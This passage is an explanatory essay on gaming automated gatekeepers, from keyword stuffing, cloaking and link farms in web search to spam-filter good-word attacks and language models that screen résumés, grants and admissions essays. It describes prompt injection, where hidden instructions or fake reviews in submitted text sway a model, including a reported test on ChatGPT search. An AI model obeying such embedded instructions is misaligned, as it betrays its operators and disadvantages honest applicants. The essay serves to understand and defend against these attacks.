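# Lessons from keyword stuffing and search spam for language models that screen applications and posts

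## Automated gatekeepers and the people who write for them

An automated gatekeeper is a system that ranks, scores, admits or blocks what people submit. Search engines rank web pages, spam filters divert unwanted mail, and hiring software sorts job applications before a recruiter opens them. Since the 1990s, people have worked out what such systems reward and written to match, which sometimes helps readers but often doesn't. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do some of this sorting for job applications, grant proposals, university essays and online posts. Some old tricks no longer work on them because they process whole passages instead of counting words. But they also follow instructions in ordinary language, so writers can try to influence them by putting instructions in the text they submit.

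No gatekeeper directly measures what its operator cares about. An employer wants to know who would do the job well but has only a document to go on, so the system relies on a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for that quality. A proxy might be a phrase from the job advertisement or a resemblance to past successful applications. Gaming means raising the score a gatekeeper gives without improving the quality that the score stands for.

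Suppose a clerk's résumé contains the line "Prepared monthly sales reports", and the advertisement asks for Excel, data analysis and stakeholder management. The clerk could change the line in three ways:

- "Prepared monthly sales reports in Excel for 14 shops." This is true, and the original left it out.
- "Applied data analysis and stakeholder management to deliver monthly sales reporting." This is the old fact in the advertisement's vocabulary.
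- "Led four analysts who automated monthly sales reporting." The clerk worked alone.

Adding Excel and the 14 shops is honest improvement. It does not make the clerk better at the job, but the original line left out something true and relevant, so the higher score is also more accurate. Borrowing the advertisement's vocabulary is gaming, because a careful reader learns nothing from the new line. Inventing four analysts is lying. Like gaming, it raises the score without raising the quality, but it needs a different remedy because even a perfect reader of documents would believe it. Only a check outside the document, such as a reference or a test, would expose it.

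Gaming the software is sometimes hard to distinguish from improving an application. If a clerk writes "spreadsheets" and the software searches for "Excel", swapping the word adds little for a human reader but corrects the software's mistake. Whether the change counts as gaming depends on whether the original score was too low, which the clerk usually can't know.

### Climbing and evading

Search engines, employers, funders and universities try to select the best entries, while spam filters and content moderation try to block the worst, and this changes what a writer gains from gaming them. Applicants compete with one another, so each place an applicant gains in the ranking may help, and it moves someone else down. A spammer's message only has to land on the right side of a threshold, so the spammer removes or disguises whatever would get it blocked and gains nothing by making it look more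 innocent than that. Spammers can also send a thousand variants and see which get through, whereas most applicants get one attempt per vacancy.

A single process can contain both kinds of gatekeeper. A funder may want the best 5% of proposals but use software only to reject the weakest 20%. Applicants first need to avoid being rejected by the software, and compete for a high ranking later, when human experts review the remaining proposals.

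### How a language model scores a file

Screening starts with extracting the text from the file. A PDF stores characters along with their position, size and colour, and extraction software keeps the characters and discards most of the rest. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, used a program called GROBID for this step when they had six models score 2,267 British grant applications, some of them PDFs.

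The alternative is optical character recognition, in which software works from a picture of the page. Sandström and Thelwall (2026) used it in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* because their 142 Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994 were printouts. The software made many errors in chemical formulae and picked up stray labels from figures, and the two researchers corrected the files by hand. An employer with thousands of résumés is unlikely to do that. The choice of method also affects gaming, because PDF extraction can pick up hidden text, which human readers cannot see, while optical character recognition usually misses it.

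Hiring software then often parses the text into fields such as employer, dates, degree and skills. Parsing errors can hurt an applicant who did nothing wrong, so some of the familiar advice to use a plain résumé layout is about avoiding these errors rather than gaming the software.

Next, the software assembles a prompt, the text the model receives. For a job application, the prompt might contain the job description, a list of requirements, an instruction to return a score from 1 to 10, and then the applicant's résumé. Thelwall and colleagues took their criteria from the funder's public website, where applicants could read them too.

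The model then generates a score, which can change from one run to the next because the model chooses its output partly at random. Thelwall and colleagues therefore submitted each application up to ten times per model, with small changes in the wording of the request, and averaged the results. Four scores of 4 and one of 5 average 4.2, which places an application slightly above one that got 4 every time. The averages are useful mainly for ranking, since the models generally gave higher scores than the human reviewers and bunched them more tightly. In one engineering and physical sciences call, the reviewers' scores averaged 4.37 on a six-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.82. The best model's scores averaged 4.70, with a standard deviation of 0.29. Small edits could therefore change an application's rank a lot. If the model's scores follow a bell curve, an edit that added 0.3 of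 a point would move an average application ahead of about a third of its competitors.

Joining the operator's instructions to the applicant's text also creates a weakness that keyword software never had. The model receives both as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and computes its answer from the whole sequence. Developers can label the two parts, and AI companies train models to give the operator's instructions priority. But training only makes the model likely to follow that priority and doesn't enforce it, so the model may follow an instruction written in a résumé.

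Prompt injection means placing text in submitted material to change how a language model handles it. Instruction injection gives the model an order, such as to rate the applicant highly. Data injection adds hidden text listing skills, experience or job requirements, without giving an order.

### University admissions

Virginia Tech has described its essay scoring system in unusual detail. It received 57,622 first-year applications for fall 2025, 10.2% more than the year before. Previously, two people scored each essay, and a third stepped in if their scores differed by more than four points on a 12-point scale. According to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025), one person and one AI model now score each essay, and a second person reads it if the scores differ by more than two points. University staff built the model from a large language model, and admissions staff still make every admission decision.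 Virginia Tech says the model's job is to confirm the human score.

Gecker (2025), in the Associated Press report *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*, adds that the university trained the model on past essays and the scoring rubric. The university told Gecker that the model can scan about 250,000 essays in under an hour and saves at least 8,000 hours of reading. The saving is roughly plausible, since each applicant writes four short essays and a human reader spends about two minutes on each, so one full reading of last year's pool would take about 7,700 hours. The extra readings that disagreements cause would reduce the saving.

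The two-point rule limits what an applicant can gain by writing for the model. If the model scores an essay more than two points higher than the human reader does, another human reads it. A boost of a point or two would not trigger that check, but the old system let two human readers differ by four points without a third opinion.

Other universities use AI differently. Gecker reports that the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill uses it to give human evaluators "data points" about essays and transcripts. At the California Institute of Technology, a chatbot interviews applicants on video about research they submit, and faculty review the recordings. Stony Brook University has tested AI summaries of essays and recommendation letters. A summary gives no score, but it can still act as a kind of gatekeeper if a busy admissions officer reads it instead of the original.

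### Grant proposals

The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity, uses AI to remove weak proposals from its biomedical funding programme before peer review. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. The foundation trained three classifiers on the full text of past proposals and the scores that reviewers gave them. Each classifier sorts a new proposal into a bottom, middle or top class. For the 2023 call, the bottom class meant a predicted score below 5.54 on a scale that runs to 8. The system flags a proposal only if all three classifiers put it in the bottom class. Two experienced evaluators then look at every flagged proposal, and the proposal goes to peer review if either has a reasonable doubt.

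Sandström and Thelwall call these classifiers large language models, which could mislead, because they belong to the older BERT family and do not take prompts. They output only a class, so they process an instruction hidden in a proposal as ordinary text. Applicants could still game them, though. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues told the evaluators that the classifiers have no criteria of their own and only exploit statistical similarities to earlier proposals. Applicants therefore have some reason to sound like past winners, and a good but unusual proposal runs a risk. The paper concedes that someone might get a nonsensical proposal past the classifiers, but considers the harm small, because peer reviewers would reject it and the foundation would lose only the reviewers' time.

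Human evaluators overturned more than a third of the classifiers' flags in both 2023 and 2025. In 2023 the classifiers flagged 98 of 493 proposals, and the evaluators reinstated 35 of them. In 2025, according to Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, the classifiers flagged 122 of 714, and people reinstated 46. For 2026, "la Caixa" Foundation's *Results of the Call* (2026) lists 800 proposals, of which 78 were eliminated after being flagged and then confirmed twice by people. Another 721 went on to peer review, and 32 won funding.

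The check is imperfect. In 2022 the foundation ran the classifiers alongside its normal process without acting on their results. One flagged proposal, which two evaluators had agreed to discard, went on to win a grant. The evaluators also discarded an eventual winner that no classifier had flagged, so the classifiers were not the only source of error. At a workshop afterwards, evaluators worried that knowing about a flag would prejudice them. The foundation answered that a wrongful rejection is far worse than an unnecessary review, and that evaluators should rescue a proposal whenever in doubt. Failing the check can also affect applicants beyond a single round. "la Caixa" Foundation's *2027 Call* (2026) bars the leaders of proposals that failed it in 2026 from leading one the following year.

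### How closely the scores follow expert judgement

A gatekeeper is easier to game when its scores follow quality only loosely. For grants, the nearest available measure of quality is the opinion of human reviewers, who often disagree with each other. Thelwall and colleagues compared rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The best of their six models, Google's Gemma 3 27B, had a correlation of 0.26 with the average reviewer score. Its correlation with individual reviewers was 0.19, compared with 0.24 between reviewers. The gap was much larger for the panel members who assess the shortlist. The model's correlation with them was 0.14, compared with 0.38 between panel members.

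Someone who used the model to pick the better of two applications would agree with the reviewers' average 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. The models were given only two sections of each application, which probably hurt their performance.

In the Swedish study, Sandström and Thelwall found an average correlation of 0.22 between model scores and expert scores. The models' scores correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.34, and their rankings were about equally good whether they received the whole proposal or only its title and summary. Sandström and Thelwall call the scores "pattern-based guesses". If different models give high scores to the same features and experts don't, a writer could aim for those features without knowing which model a funder uses. Neither study tested whether anyone can do this. Both studies used small and medium-sized models that a funder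 can run offline, so stronger models might do better.

Thelwall and colleagues think such scores might help find the weakest proposals or replace one reviewer at the first stage, but not replace the final panel. They also warn that applicants may start writing for AI instead of for experts.

### Hiring and moderation

In hiring, a typical system parses résumés, compares them with the job description and gives the recruiter a ranked list or a set of summaries. Recruiters generally still choose whom to interview, and managers choose whom to hire. But if 1,000 people apply and the recruiter opens only the top 50 files, the other 950 are in practice rejected because of their rank.

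It is hard to say how many employers work this way. Bloomberg Law's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) mentions AI screening of job applicants as established corporate practice, but adoption figures need careful reading, particularly when they come from companies that sell the software. "Uses AI in hiring" can mean anything from scheduling interviews to rejecting candidates, and a vendor's customers are not a fair sample of employers. An official of the main US association of admissions counsellors told Gecker that the extent of AI use in admissions is also difficult to gauge.

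On a large online platform, software typically estimates how likely each post is to break a rule. It may remove the clearest cases automatically and send doubtful ones to human moderators. Staff write the rules, set the thresholds and hear at least some appeals. Most posts appear or disappear without any employee looking at them, so human judgement plays a much smaller part than it does at Virginia Tech or the "la Caixa" Foundation.

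### What different kinds of evidence can show

The history of search engines, spam filters and older screening software shows what people do over many years when a good score is worth money, and how operators respond. But those systems mostly counted things such as words and links, so tricks that worked on them may fail on a language model. Theory helps to sort out which lessons carry over. A mathematical model can show when gaming ruins a score and when it leaves the ranking intact, but the answer depends on assumptions, above all about who can easily game the score.

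Experiments can isolate cause and effect. A researcher changes one line of a résumé, holds everything else fixed and measures how far the score moves. However, the result applies to a particular model and prompt, and companies replace models within months. Researchers also have to examine real submissions to estimate how many applicants have tried the trick, and their count will be skewed towards tactics that leave traces. They can search files for hidden text, but a résumé reworded to raise a model's score looks much like one that is simply well written. Finding a tactic in use also does not show that it worked. The "la Caixa" Foundation's figures show how often people overruled its classifiers, but not whether any applicants had tailored their writing to those classifiers.

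## Three decades of manipulation in web search

Early search engines such as WebCrawler, AltaVista and Lycos ranked a page mainly by the words on it and in its address, both of which the page's author controlled. *Adversarial Web Search* (Castillo and Davison, 2010) surveys about 250 publications on what followed. As search engines added signals that they hoped authors could not control, spammers kept finding ways to manipulate them.

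A high position was worth money because people rarely look far down the results. *On the Evolution of Search Engine Rankings* (Metaxas, 2009) cites a study of query logs in which people looked no further than the first ten results 85% of the time. But each visitor was worth little. Castillo and Davison report an estimate that in 2005 a referral earned a few dollars per sale at Amazon or eBay, about $6 per sale of Viagra, and $20 to $40 per new member of a pornographic site. Few visitors bought anything, so a spammer needed millions of page views and had to use methods that software could repeat across thousands of pages. A job applicant, by contrast, can gain a salary from one success.

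### Word counts and keyword stuffing

Early engines matched queries to pages using the vector model, which ignores word order. It weights each word on a page by multiplying the word's share of all the words on the page by a measure of how rare the word is across the whole collection. The word "the" gets almost no weight because nearly every page contains it.

Suppose a 200-word page about home loans contains "mortgage" three times, or 1.5% of its words. Adding the word 97 more times raises its share to 34% and its weight about 22-fold. This is keyword stuffing, which means adding words to raise a page's rank rather than to inform readers. Spammers also added popular but unrelated terms to match more queries, or worked their phrases into articles copied from other sites. According to Metaxas, search engines had already shown that rank could be bought. In 1996 they began selling keywords to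 advertisers, whose links then ranked higher.

A better formula removes most of the reward for repetition. Okapi BM25, which researchers developed in the 1990s, replaces the word's share of the page with

f × (k1 + 1) / (f + k1)

where f is the number of times the word appears and k1 is a constant, here 1.2. The full formula also adjusts for the length of the page, which this example leaves out. One appearance scores 1.00, three score 1.57, ten score 1.96 and a hundred score 2.17. The score never reaches 2.2, however often the word appears. The 97 extra mentions of "mortgage" that raised the weight 22-fold under the old formula now raise it by 38%.

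BM25 limits how much each word can add to a page's score, but not how many different words can add to it. Before weighting for rarity, going from three mentions of "mortgage" to a hundred adds only 0.60, while the first mention of "refinance" adds 1.00 if the searcher also typed that word. Spammers therefore benefit from mentioning, once or twice each, all the words a searcher might type. A thorough, honest page also uses many of those words, so this kind of stuffing is harder to tell from good writing than repetition is.

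### Hidden text and cloaking

Stuffed pages put readers off, so spammers looked for ways to show the keywords only to search engines. A crawler, the program that fetches pages for a search engine, typically read a page's code without displaying the page as a browser would. Spammers could give text the same colour as the background, shrink it until nobody could read it, or place it beyond the edge of the window, and the crawler would still index it. In 2010 Castillo and Davison called such text an old and generally useless approach, because well-designed crawlers recognised it.

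In cloaking, the web server recognises the crawler, for example by its network address, and sends it a different page from the one people see. To catch this, a search engine can fetch the page twice as a crawler and twice as an ordinary browser. If the two crawler copies match and the two browser copies match, but the pairs differ, the page is probably cloaked. Fetching every page four times would take too many resources, so search engines can check only suspicious ones. The check also requires the crawler to pose as a human visitor, which breaks the accepted rules of conduct for crawlers.

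Cloaking, or sending crawlers a different page from the one visitors see, doesn't prove bad intent, because some sites send crawlers a copy without advertisements or menus. But *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web* reports that Perkins, an early writer on search spam, regarded all such cloaking as spam, whatever the content.

Unlike visible keyword stuffing, hidden text and cloaking give the machine and the human different versions of a page. An operator can look for that difference without judging the page's quality. Search engines narrowed the gap by making crawlers behave more like browsers. Hiring software that extracts text from PDFs reopens it, because the software can pick up text that a human reader doesn't see.

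### Detecting spam from its text

In *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006) drew a random sample of 17,168 English-language pages from 105 million that Microsoft's MSN Search had crawled in August 2004. They inspected each page and judged 2,364 of them (13.8%) to be spam. In separate samples by domain, about 70% of .biz pages were spam, while the .edu sample contained none. The true figures were probably higher, because the crawler already filtered out some spam and favoured well-connected pages.

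The researchers then looked for measurable signs of spam. One was how much a page shrank when compressed, since repeated text compresses well. Among pages that shrank to a quarter of their size or less, 70% were spam. Another was how common a page's three-word sequences were across the web. Spam was more frequent among pages with very rare sequences, such as those made of random dictionary words, and among pages with very common ones, such as those that repeated themselves.

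No single sign worked well. The best, compressibility, caught only 28% of the spam. A classifier that combined all the signs caught 2,037 of the 2,364 spam pages, or 86.2%, and wrongly flagged 199 of the 14,804 legitimate ones, or 1.3%. If that error rate held for all the English pages in the crawl, the classifier would have flagged around 660,000 legitimate pages.

The test also used spam from a single month, written by spammers who had not seen the detector and so could not adapt to it. Many of the signs it used, such as repetition and odd word sequences, came from clumsy machine writing, and a spammer with a language model can now produce fluent text without them.

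### Links as votes

Since authors controlled their own words, search engines looked for evidence on other people's pages. In late 1996 Lycos gained popularity by ranking sites partly on how many others linked to them. Spammers responded with link farms, groups of pages that exist to link to a page the spammer wants to promote. Google's founders published a more robust method, PageRank, in 1998. It gives a link more weight if it comes from an important page:

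PR(p) = (1 − c)/N + c × Σ PR(v)/L(v)

The sum runs over every page v that links to page p. L(v) is the number of links on page v, N is the number of pages on the web, and c is a constant called the damping factor, usually 0.85. The formula describes someone who follows a random link 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random page on the web. A page's PageRank is roughly the share of time this person spends on it. One link from a major newspaper can raise a page's PageRank more than thousands of links from obscure pages, and according to Metaxas the existing link farms had little effect on PageRank.

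The weak point is the first term. Every page receives (1 − c)/N just for existing, so a spammer can manufacture PageRank by manufacturing pages. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, worked out the best way to do this. The spammer creates k boosting pages that link only to the target page. The target links back only to them, and any links the spammer can get from outside the farm also point to the target. Its score is then

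PR(target) = [cλ + (1 − c)(ck + 1)/N] / (1 − c²)

where λ is the PageRank that the outside links pass on, before damping.

Dividing by 1 − c² accounts for the loop between the target and the boosting pages. The target passes 85% of its score to them and they pass 85% of that back, so 72% returns each time around the loop. The sum 1 + c² + c⁴ + … equals 1/(1 − c²), or about 3.6. The outside links would add cλ to the score of a page without a farm, and the farm raises their contribution to 3.6 times that. The boosting pages also add score of their own. With 1,000 of them and no outside links, the target scores at least 460 times as much as the average page.

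Spammers could gain more by cooperating. If two spammers, each with 1,000 boosting pages, link their target pages to each other instead of back to the boosting pages, both targets rise from 460 to 851 times the average. Larger alliances don't always benefit every member. In a ring of ten farms of different sizes, the largest farm's target would do better on its own.

PageRank manipulation also worked in practice. Castillo and Davison cite a study that ranked 100 million pages by PageRank and found that 11 of the top 20 had got there through link manipulation. It is less clear whether spammers built link farms of the optimal shape. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina pointed out that such a regular structure is easy to detect, so spammers might give up some rank to disguise it. An industry article, Search Engine Roundtable's *Link Spam Alliances Paper Shows Old School Techniques*, objected that good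 link spammers no longer connected their pages to one another and instead got links from as many pages as possible.

People could also manipulate search results through the clickable words of a link, which Google used as a description of the page they led to. This helped Google recognise IBM as a computer company even though IBM never said so on its own page. Bloggers exploited it by linking the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's official page, and during the 2004 election several search engines returned that page first for the phrase. Google eventually changed its ranking to stop such stunts.

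### Trusted sites and borrowed links

TrustRank, which Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen proposed in 2004, removes the reward for merely creating pages. Human editors choose a small set of trustworthy pages, and the random jumps in the PageRank calculation lead only to those. A page then scores well only if a chain of links leads to it from the trusted set. In the link farm formula, the term containing k disappears, so 1,000 boosting pages contribute nothing by themselves. However, λ remains and the loop still multiplies it, so a spammer who can get a link from a trusted site still benefits.

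Castillo and Davison report that TrustRank was very effective at demoting spam in several studies, but that it tended to favour large communities on popular topics. *Topical TrustRank* addressed this by calculating trust separately for each topic, which cut spam among the top-ranked sites by up to 43.1% compared with TrustRank. Leskovec and Ghashami (2023) were still teaching TrustRank at Stanford as the solution to link spam. Commercial search engines have not made public how much they used it.

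The easiest way to get a link from a respectable site was to post it in the comments. In 2005 Google, Yahoo and MSN Search agreed with the main blogging companies on a "nofollow" label for links that search engines should give no weight. Blogging software could add it to links in comments automatically. Comment spam was still widespread in 2010, and Castillo and Davison knew of no published study of whether the label had helped. By 2009 about 2.7% of links carried it, but almost three quarters of those led to other pages on the same site, apparently because site owners were using the label to steer PageRank towards the pages they preferred.

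Search engines had shifted their focus from what a page contained to who vouched for it, first through links and then through trust. This made rankings harder to manipulate, but it also gave people a reason to buy or steal a good reputation.

### The optimization trade

A legitimate business, search engine optimization (SEO), grew up alongside the spam. SEO aims to raise a site's position in the unpaid results, and according to Fortune (2024), it was a $76 billion business in 2023. Much of it also helps readers, for example when a site replaces a vague title with a clear one.

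The boundary with spam has always been fuzzy. In 2001, Perkins proposed defining spam as any attempt to deceive a search engine's relevance algorithm, and excluding anything that a site would do if search engines didn't exist or that a search engine has permitted in writing. Many ordinary changes fit neither description. For example, the clerk who replaced "spreadsheets" with "Excel" needed to do so only because of the software, but the change deceived nobody.

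Search companies avoided disclosing exactly what their rankings rewarded. Castillo and Davison explain that if a company published its most important ranking features, sites would optimize for them and make them useless. Metaxas argues that secrecy is no defence, because people work out the rules by experiment. Secrecy did at least make gaming less precise. Spammers who don't know which signals count have to try every one they suspect, which takes more work and leaves more traces.

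Spam also puts pressure on site owners who would rather not use it. A spammer may copy a good article and outrank the site that published it, which may tempt that site's owner to use the same methods.

### Penalties and Google's big updates

In February 2011 the New York Times reported that the department store J.C. Penney had spent months at or near the top of Google's results for searches such as "dresses", "bedding" and "area rugs". An expert working with the newspaper found links to Penney that used such phrases on about 2,000 pages, many of them unrelated to clothes or furniture. Google staff then demoted the site by hand, and it fell from 1st to 68th place for "living room furniture" in two hours. Penney said it had not authorised the links and dismissed its SEO company. Searchers who clicked through to Penney still found dresses, so the manipulation mainly harmed the shops ranked below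 it.

In February 2011, Google released Panda, an update that lowered the rank of sites with a lot of thin or copied content. To develop it, Google asked people questions such as whether they would trust a site with their credit card, then looked for measurable features of sites that matched the answers. Google said Panda noticeably affected 11.8% of US searches. Penguin, released in April 2012, targeted manipulative links and keyword stuffing and affected about 3.1% of searches in English.

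Penguin created a new risk for honest sites. A site can't control who links to it, so a competitor could buy spam links to a rival's site and hope that Google would demote it. Google introduced a tool for disowning links in October 2012, and in 2016 it changed Penguin to ignore bad links instead of demoting the site.

The percentages Google gave for Panda and Penguin measure how many searches changed, not how many improved or how many honest sites lost rank by mistake. Recovery from a penalty was uneven. Google restored BMW's website quickly in 2006, but Castillo and Davison say most blacklisted sites may find the process difficult and slow. In US courts, Google has defended its rankings as opinions protected by the First Amendment.

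### A year of product-review searches

Search engines publish so little that much of the evidence about whether they are succeeding against spam comes from outsiders who record their results. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, ran 7,392 searches of the form "best headphones" and saved the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which shows Google's results. They ran the searches in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. For comparison, they ran the same searches on ChatNoir, a research engine that applies the BM25 ranking formula to a fixed collection of 200 million popular pages.

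The researchers counted affiliate links, which earn the site a commission when a reader buys something through them. These links give the site's owners a reason to care more about clicks than about testing headphones, though a review that contains them can still be honest.

| Source of pages | Share with affiliate links |
|---|---|
| Bing | 42% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% |
| Startpage (Google) | 29% |
| ChatNoir (BM25) | 18% |
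| English pages in the collection | 2.35% |

On average, higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links, simpler language and more repetitive text. These averages, taken over many thousands of pages, could not predict where a particular page would rank.

ChatNoir's results are weak evidence that a formula from the 1990s beats Google, because ChatNoir searched a smaller collection and found fewer reviews of any kind (39% of its results, compared with 54% for Startpage). Bevendorff and colleagues also point out that SEO targets the live search engines, and nobody gains much by writing for ChatNoir, so it looks more robust than it is. An employer who tests a new screening model on old résumés would overestimate its robustness in the same way, because nobody wrote those résumés to fool it.

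Google's updates helped, but mostly for a short time. After the updates of August and September 2022, several spam sites disappeared from the most frequent results, and the number of affiliate links dropped sharply on pages from the sites that used them most. Affiliate pages then slowly regained ground until the next update. The same two updates also took some places in the results away from all the major sites, including reputable ones. Over the whole year, Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam and Bing's contained much less, but the vocabulary of the results became more repetitive on all the engines. The study covers only product reviews, which are unusually lucrative, so its figures are weak evidence about other kinds of searches, such as those for a bus timetable.

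### Renting a good name

Magazines were the most common newcomers among the top sites in the Startpage results. Bevendorff and colleagues suspect that adding a low-quality review section to a respected site is lucrative. Some of the outright spam sites had once been genuine, and someone had probably bought or hijacked them. In both cases the publisher exploits a reputation built on other content, which TrustRank did not prevent.

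Google changed its spam policies in March 2024 to cover three practices. The first, "scaled content abuse", is producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings. The rule applies whether people or software write the pages, so Google does not have to prove that a text came from AI. The second, "expired domain abuse", is buying a lapsed web address to exploit its old reputation. The third, "site reputation abuse", is publishing outside content on an established site to take advantage of that site's standing in the rankings. In November 2024 Google added that the host's involvement in producing the content does not exempt it.

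Publishers objected, since many newspapers earn money from coupon pages and shopping guides that partners produce. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act into whether Google was demoting publishers unfairly. The Commission was concerned that the policy might penalize a common and legitimate way for publishers to earn money. Google said that the policy protected users from spam and that the investigation was misguided. Both positions have some merit, because a shopping guide that a newspaper has carefully checked may look much the same as one from a partner that has merely rented the newspaper's web address.

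### Pages written for AI answers

Search engines and chatbots now answer many questions directly, typically by retrieving web pages and having a language model write an answer from them. Anyone who wants to influence the answer has to get a page retrieved and then get the model to repeat the page's content. Some SEO companies sell this as generative engine optimization, and researchers have tested it in the laboratory.

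Hidden text, a trick that search engines learned to recognise long ago, has worked on ChatGPT's search function. In December 2024 the Guardian tested the function on a fake product page for a camera. ChatGPT's assessment of the ordinary page was positive but balanced. When the page contained hidden instructions to be favourable (instruction injection), the assessment was entirely positive. Hidden fake reviews also influenced the answer, even without an instruction (data injection).

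Manipulation doesn't always require hidden text. In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, published a made-up ranking of technology journalists by how well they ate hot dogs, and put himself first. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating it. Few people had written about the subject, so hardly anything on the web contradicted him. A false claim about mortgages would have had to compete with thousands of other pages.

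The effect of deliberate campaigns is less clear. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network called Pravda 33% of the time. NewsGuard had picked claims the network was spreading, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary use. Later that year, Alyukov and colleagues published a small audit of four chatbots in Harvard's Misinformation Review and found that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation. They thought a lack of reliable pages on a topic explained the problem better than a successful campaign to flood the web.

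A résumé is more like the hot dog ranking than a page about mortgages, because the applicant writes it and the screening model often has nothing else to compare it with.

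## Spam filters and content moderation

E-mail spammers only need to get past a filter, whereas web spammers compete for rank. Mail providers first examined the words, as search engines did, and later paid more attention to the sender. Social media platforms used some of these methods to screen posts, with less success.

### From fixed rules to statistics

The first spam filters applied rules that programmers wrote by hand. Paul Graham spent about six months writing such rules. He reports in *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) that looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the legitimate mail. The last few per cent of spam were much harder to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate mail.

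Graham then tried a statistical filter. It counted how often each word appeared in about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 legitimate ones, and used the counts to estimate the probability that a message containing the word was spam. To judge a new message, it combined the fifteen words whose probabilities were furthest from 50%. The filter found clues that Graham had not thought of, such as "ff0000", the code for bright red text, which was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term. It missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones, though Graham tested it only on his own mail. Researchers had already applied the method to spam by 1998, but Graham told Haskins in an interview that he had found a variant that worked well and was easy to implement.

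Graham also proposed giving every user two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam, so that the filter could keep learning. If a spammer misspelled a word to get around a fixed rule, the filter would then have a better clue than the correct spelling, because legitimate senders rarely misspell the word in the same way. He expected that spammers would have to make their messages too bland to sell anything, and would eventually give up. They did not give up, and six years later *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) cited an estimate of more than 120 billion spam messages a day.

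### How a few innocent words change the result

Graham's filter was a version of naive Bayes, a method that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence and multiplies the pieces together:

odds of spam = starting odds × the product, over all the words, of P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)

P(word | spam) is the share of spam messages that contain the word, and P(word | legitimate) is the share of legitimate messages that do. The method is "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently, which they don't.

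Suppose half of all incoming mail is spam, so the odds start even. If a message contains three words that are each 20 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, the odds that it is spam are 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000 to 1. The spammer then keeps the same sales pitch but adds six words that are each five times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. This divides the odds by 5 six times, or by 15,625 in total, so they are now almost 2 to 1 that the message is legitimate.

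Real filters are often easier to get past than this, because they block a message only when the evidence is strong. Graham's threshold was a 90% probability of spam, or odds of 9 to 1. Adding just five of the six words would lower the odds to 2.6 to 1 and get the message through.

Spam can even get past a filter by accident. One of the few messages that got past Graham's was an advertisement that mentioned the programming languages Perl and Python, which came up constantly in his legitimate mail. Most people's filters would have treated those words as neutral. Graham therefore wanted each user to have a personal filter, since a spammer could not tune one message to get past them all.

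### The good-word attack

A good-word attack adds words to spam to make it look legitimate. It is keyword stuffing done to lower a score instead of raising one. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) trained two filters on 500,000 messages that volunteer Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy. Both methods give each word a weight and add up the weights, but maximum entropy chooses the weights to separate the two kinds of mail as well as possible. Lowd and Meek set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail in the test data, a high figure that they attributed partly to users' labelling mistakes. They then calculated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

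| What the attacker knows | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Only public collections of text | 112 | 149 |
| Results of a few thousand test messages | 59 | 20 |
| Results of more than 60,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers had already tried them. Common English words helped a little, but the attacker needed about 850 to 2,100 of them. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) cites these results as evidence that such attacks were ineffective against naive Bayes. That is true of these cruder attacks, but the more effective one needed only 112 well-chosen words, about a paragraph, and finding them took no access to the filter.

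The maximum entropy filter was the more accurate of the two on ordinary mail and missed 31% less spam, so an operator choosing on accuracy alone would have picked it. But it was far easier to defeat once the attacker could send test messages, because it gave some individual words very large weights.

In 2005, Lowd and Meek considered several defences. Looking for lists of unrelated words would not help for long, since an attacker could put the words into plausible sentences. They suggested that a language model might do this automatically. Making the filter's answers slightly random would only force the attacker to send more test messages. Frequent retraining was the only defence they found effective. Before retraining, the attacks reduced the amount of spam the filters blocked by between 63% and almost 100%. Lowd and Meek then added 5,000 messages to the training data, in which the spam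 was disguised in the same way, and gave these messages extra weight. Both filters then blocked about as much spam as they had before the attacks.

But the spam in the second test used words from the same lists as the spam in the retraining data. The experiment therefore shows that a filter can recover from a trick once its operator has examples of it, but not that the filter can resist the next trick. Retraining helps only if operators can do it faster than spammers find new words. Lowd and Meek said they assumed "(and hope!)" that operators can.

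Retraining also lets attackers manipulate the filter, because it learns from mail they send. Nelson and colleagues (2008) showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make a filter misclassify so much legitimate mail that the filter became unusable. One of the two defences they tried greatly reduced the damage.

### What a spammer earns

Kanich and colleagues measured the income from spam by infiltrating Storm, a botnet (a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely). They changed the links in some of the spam Storm was already sending so that they led to a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy's website. The copy took no money, but the researchers counted each attempted purchase as a sale.

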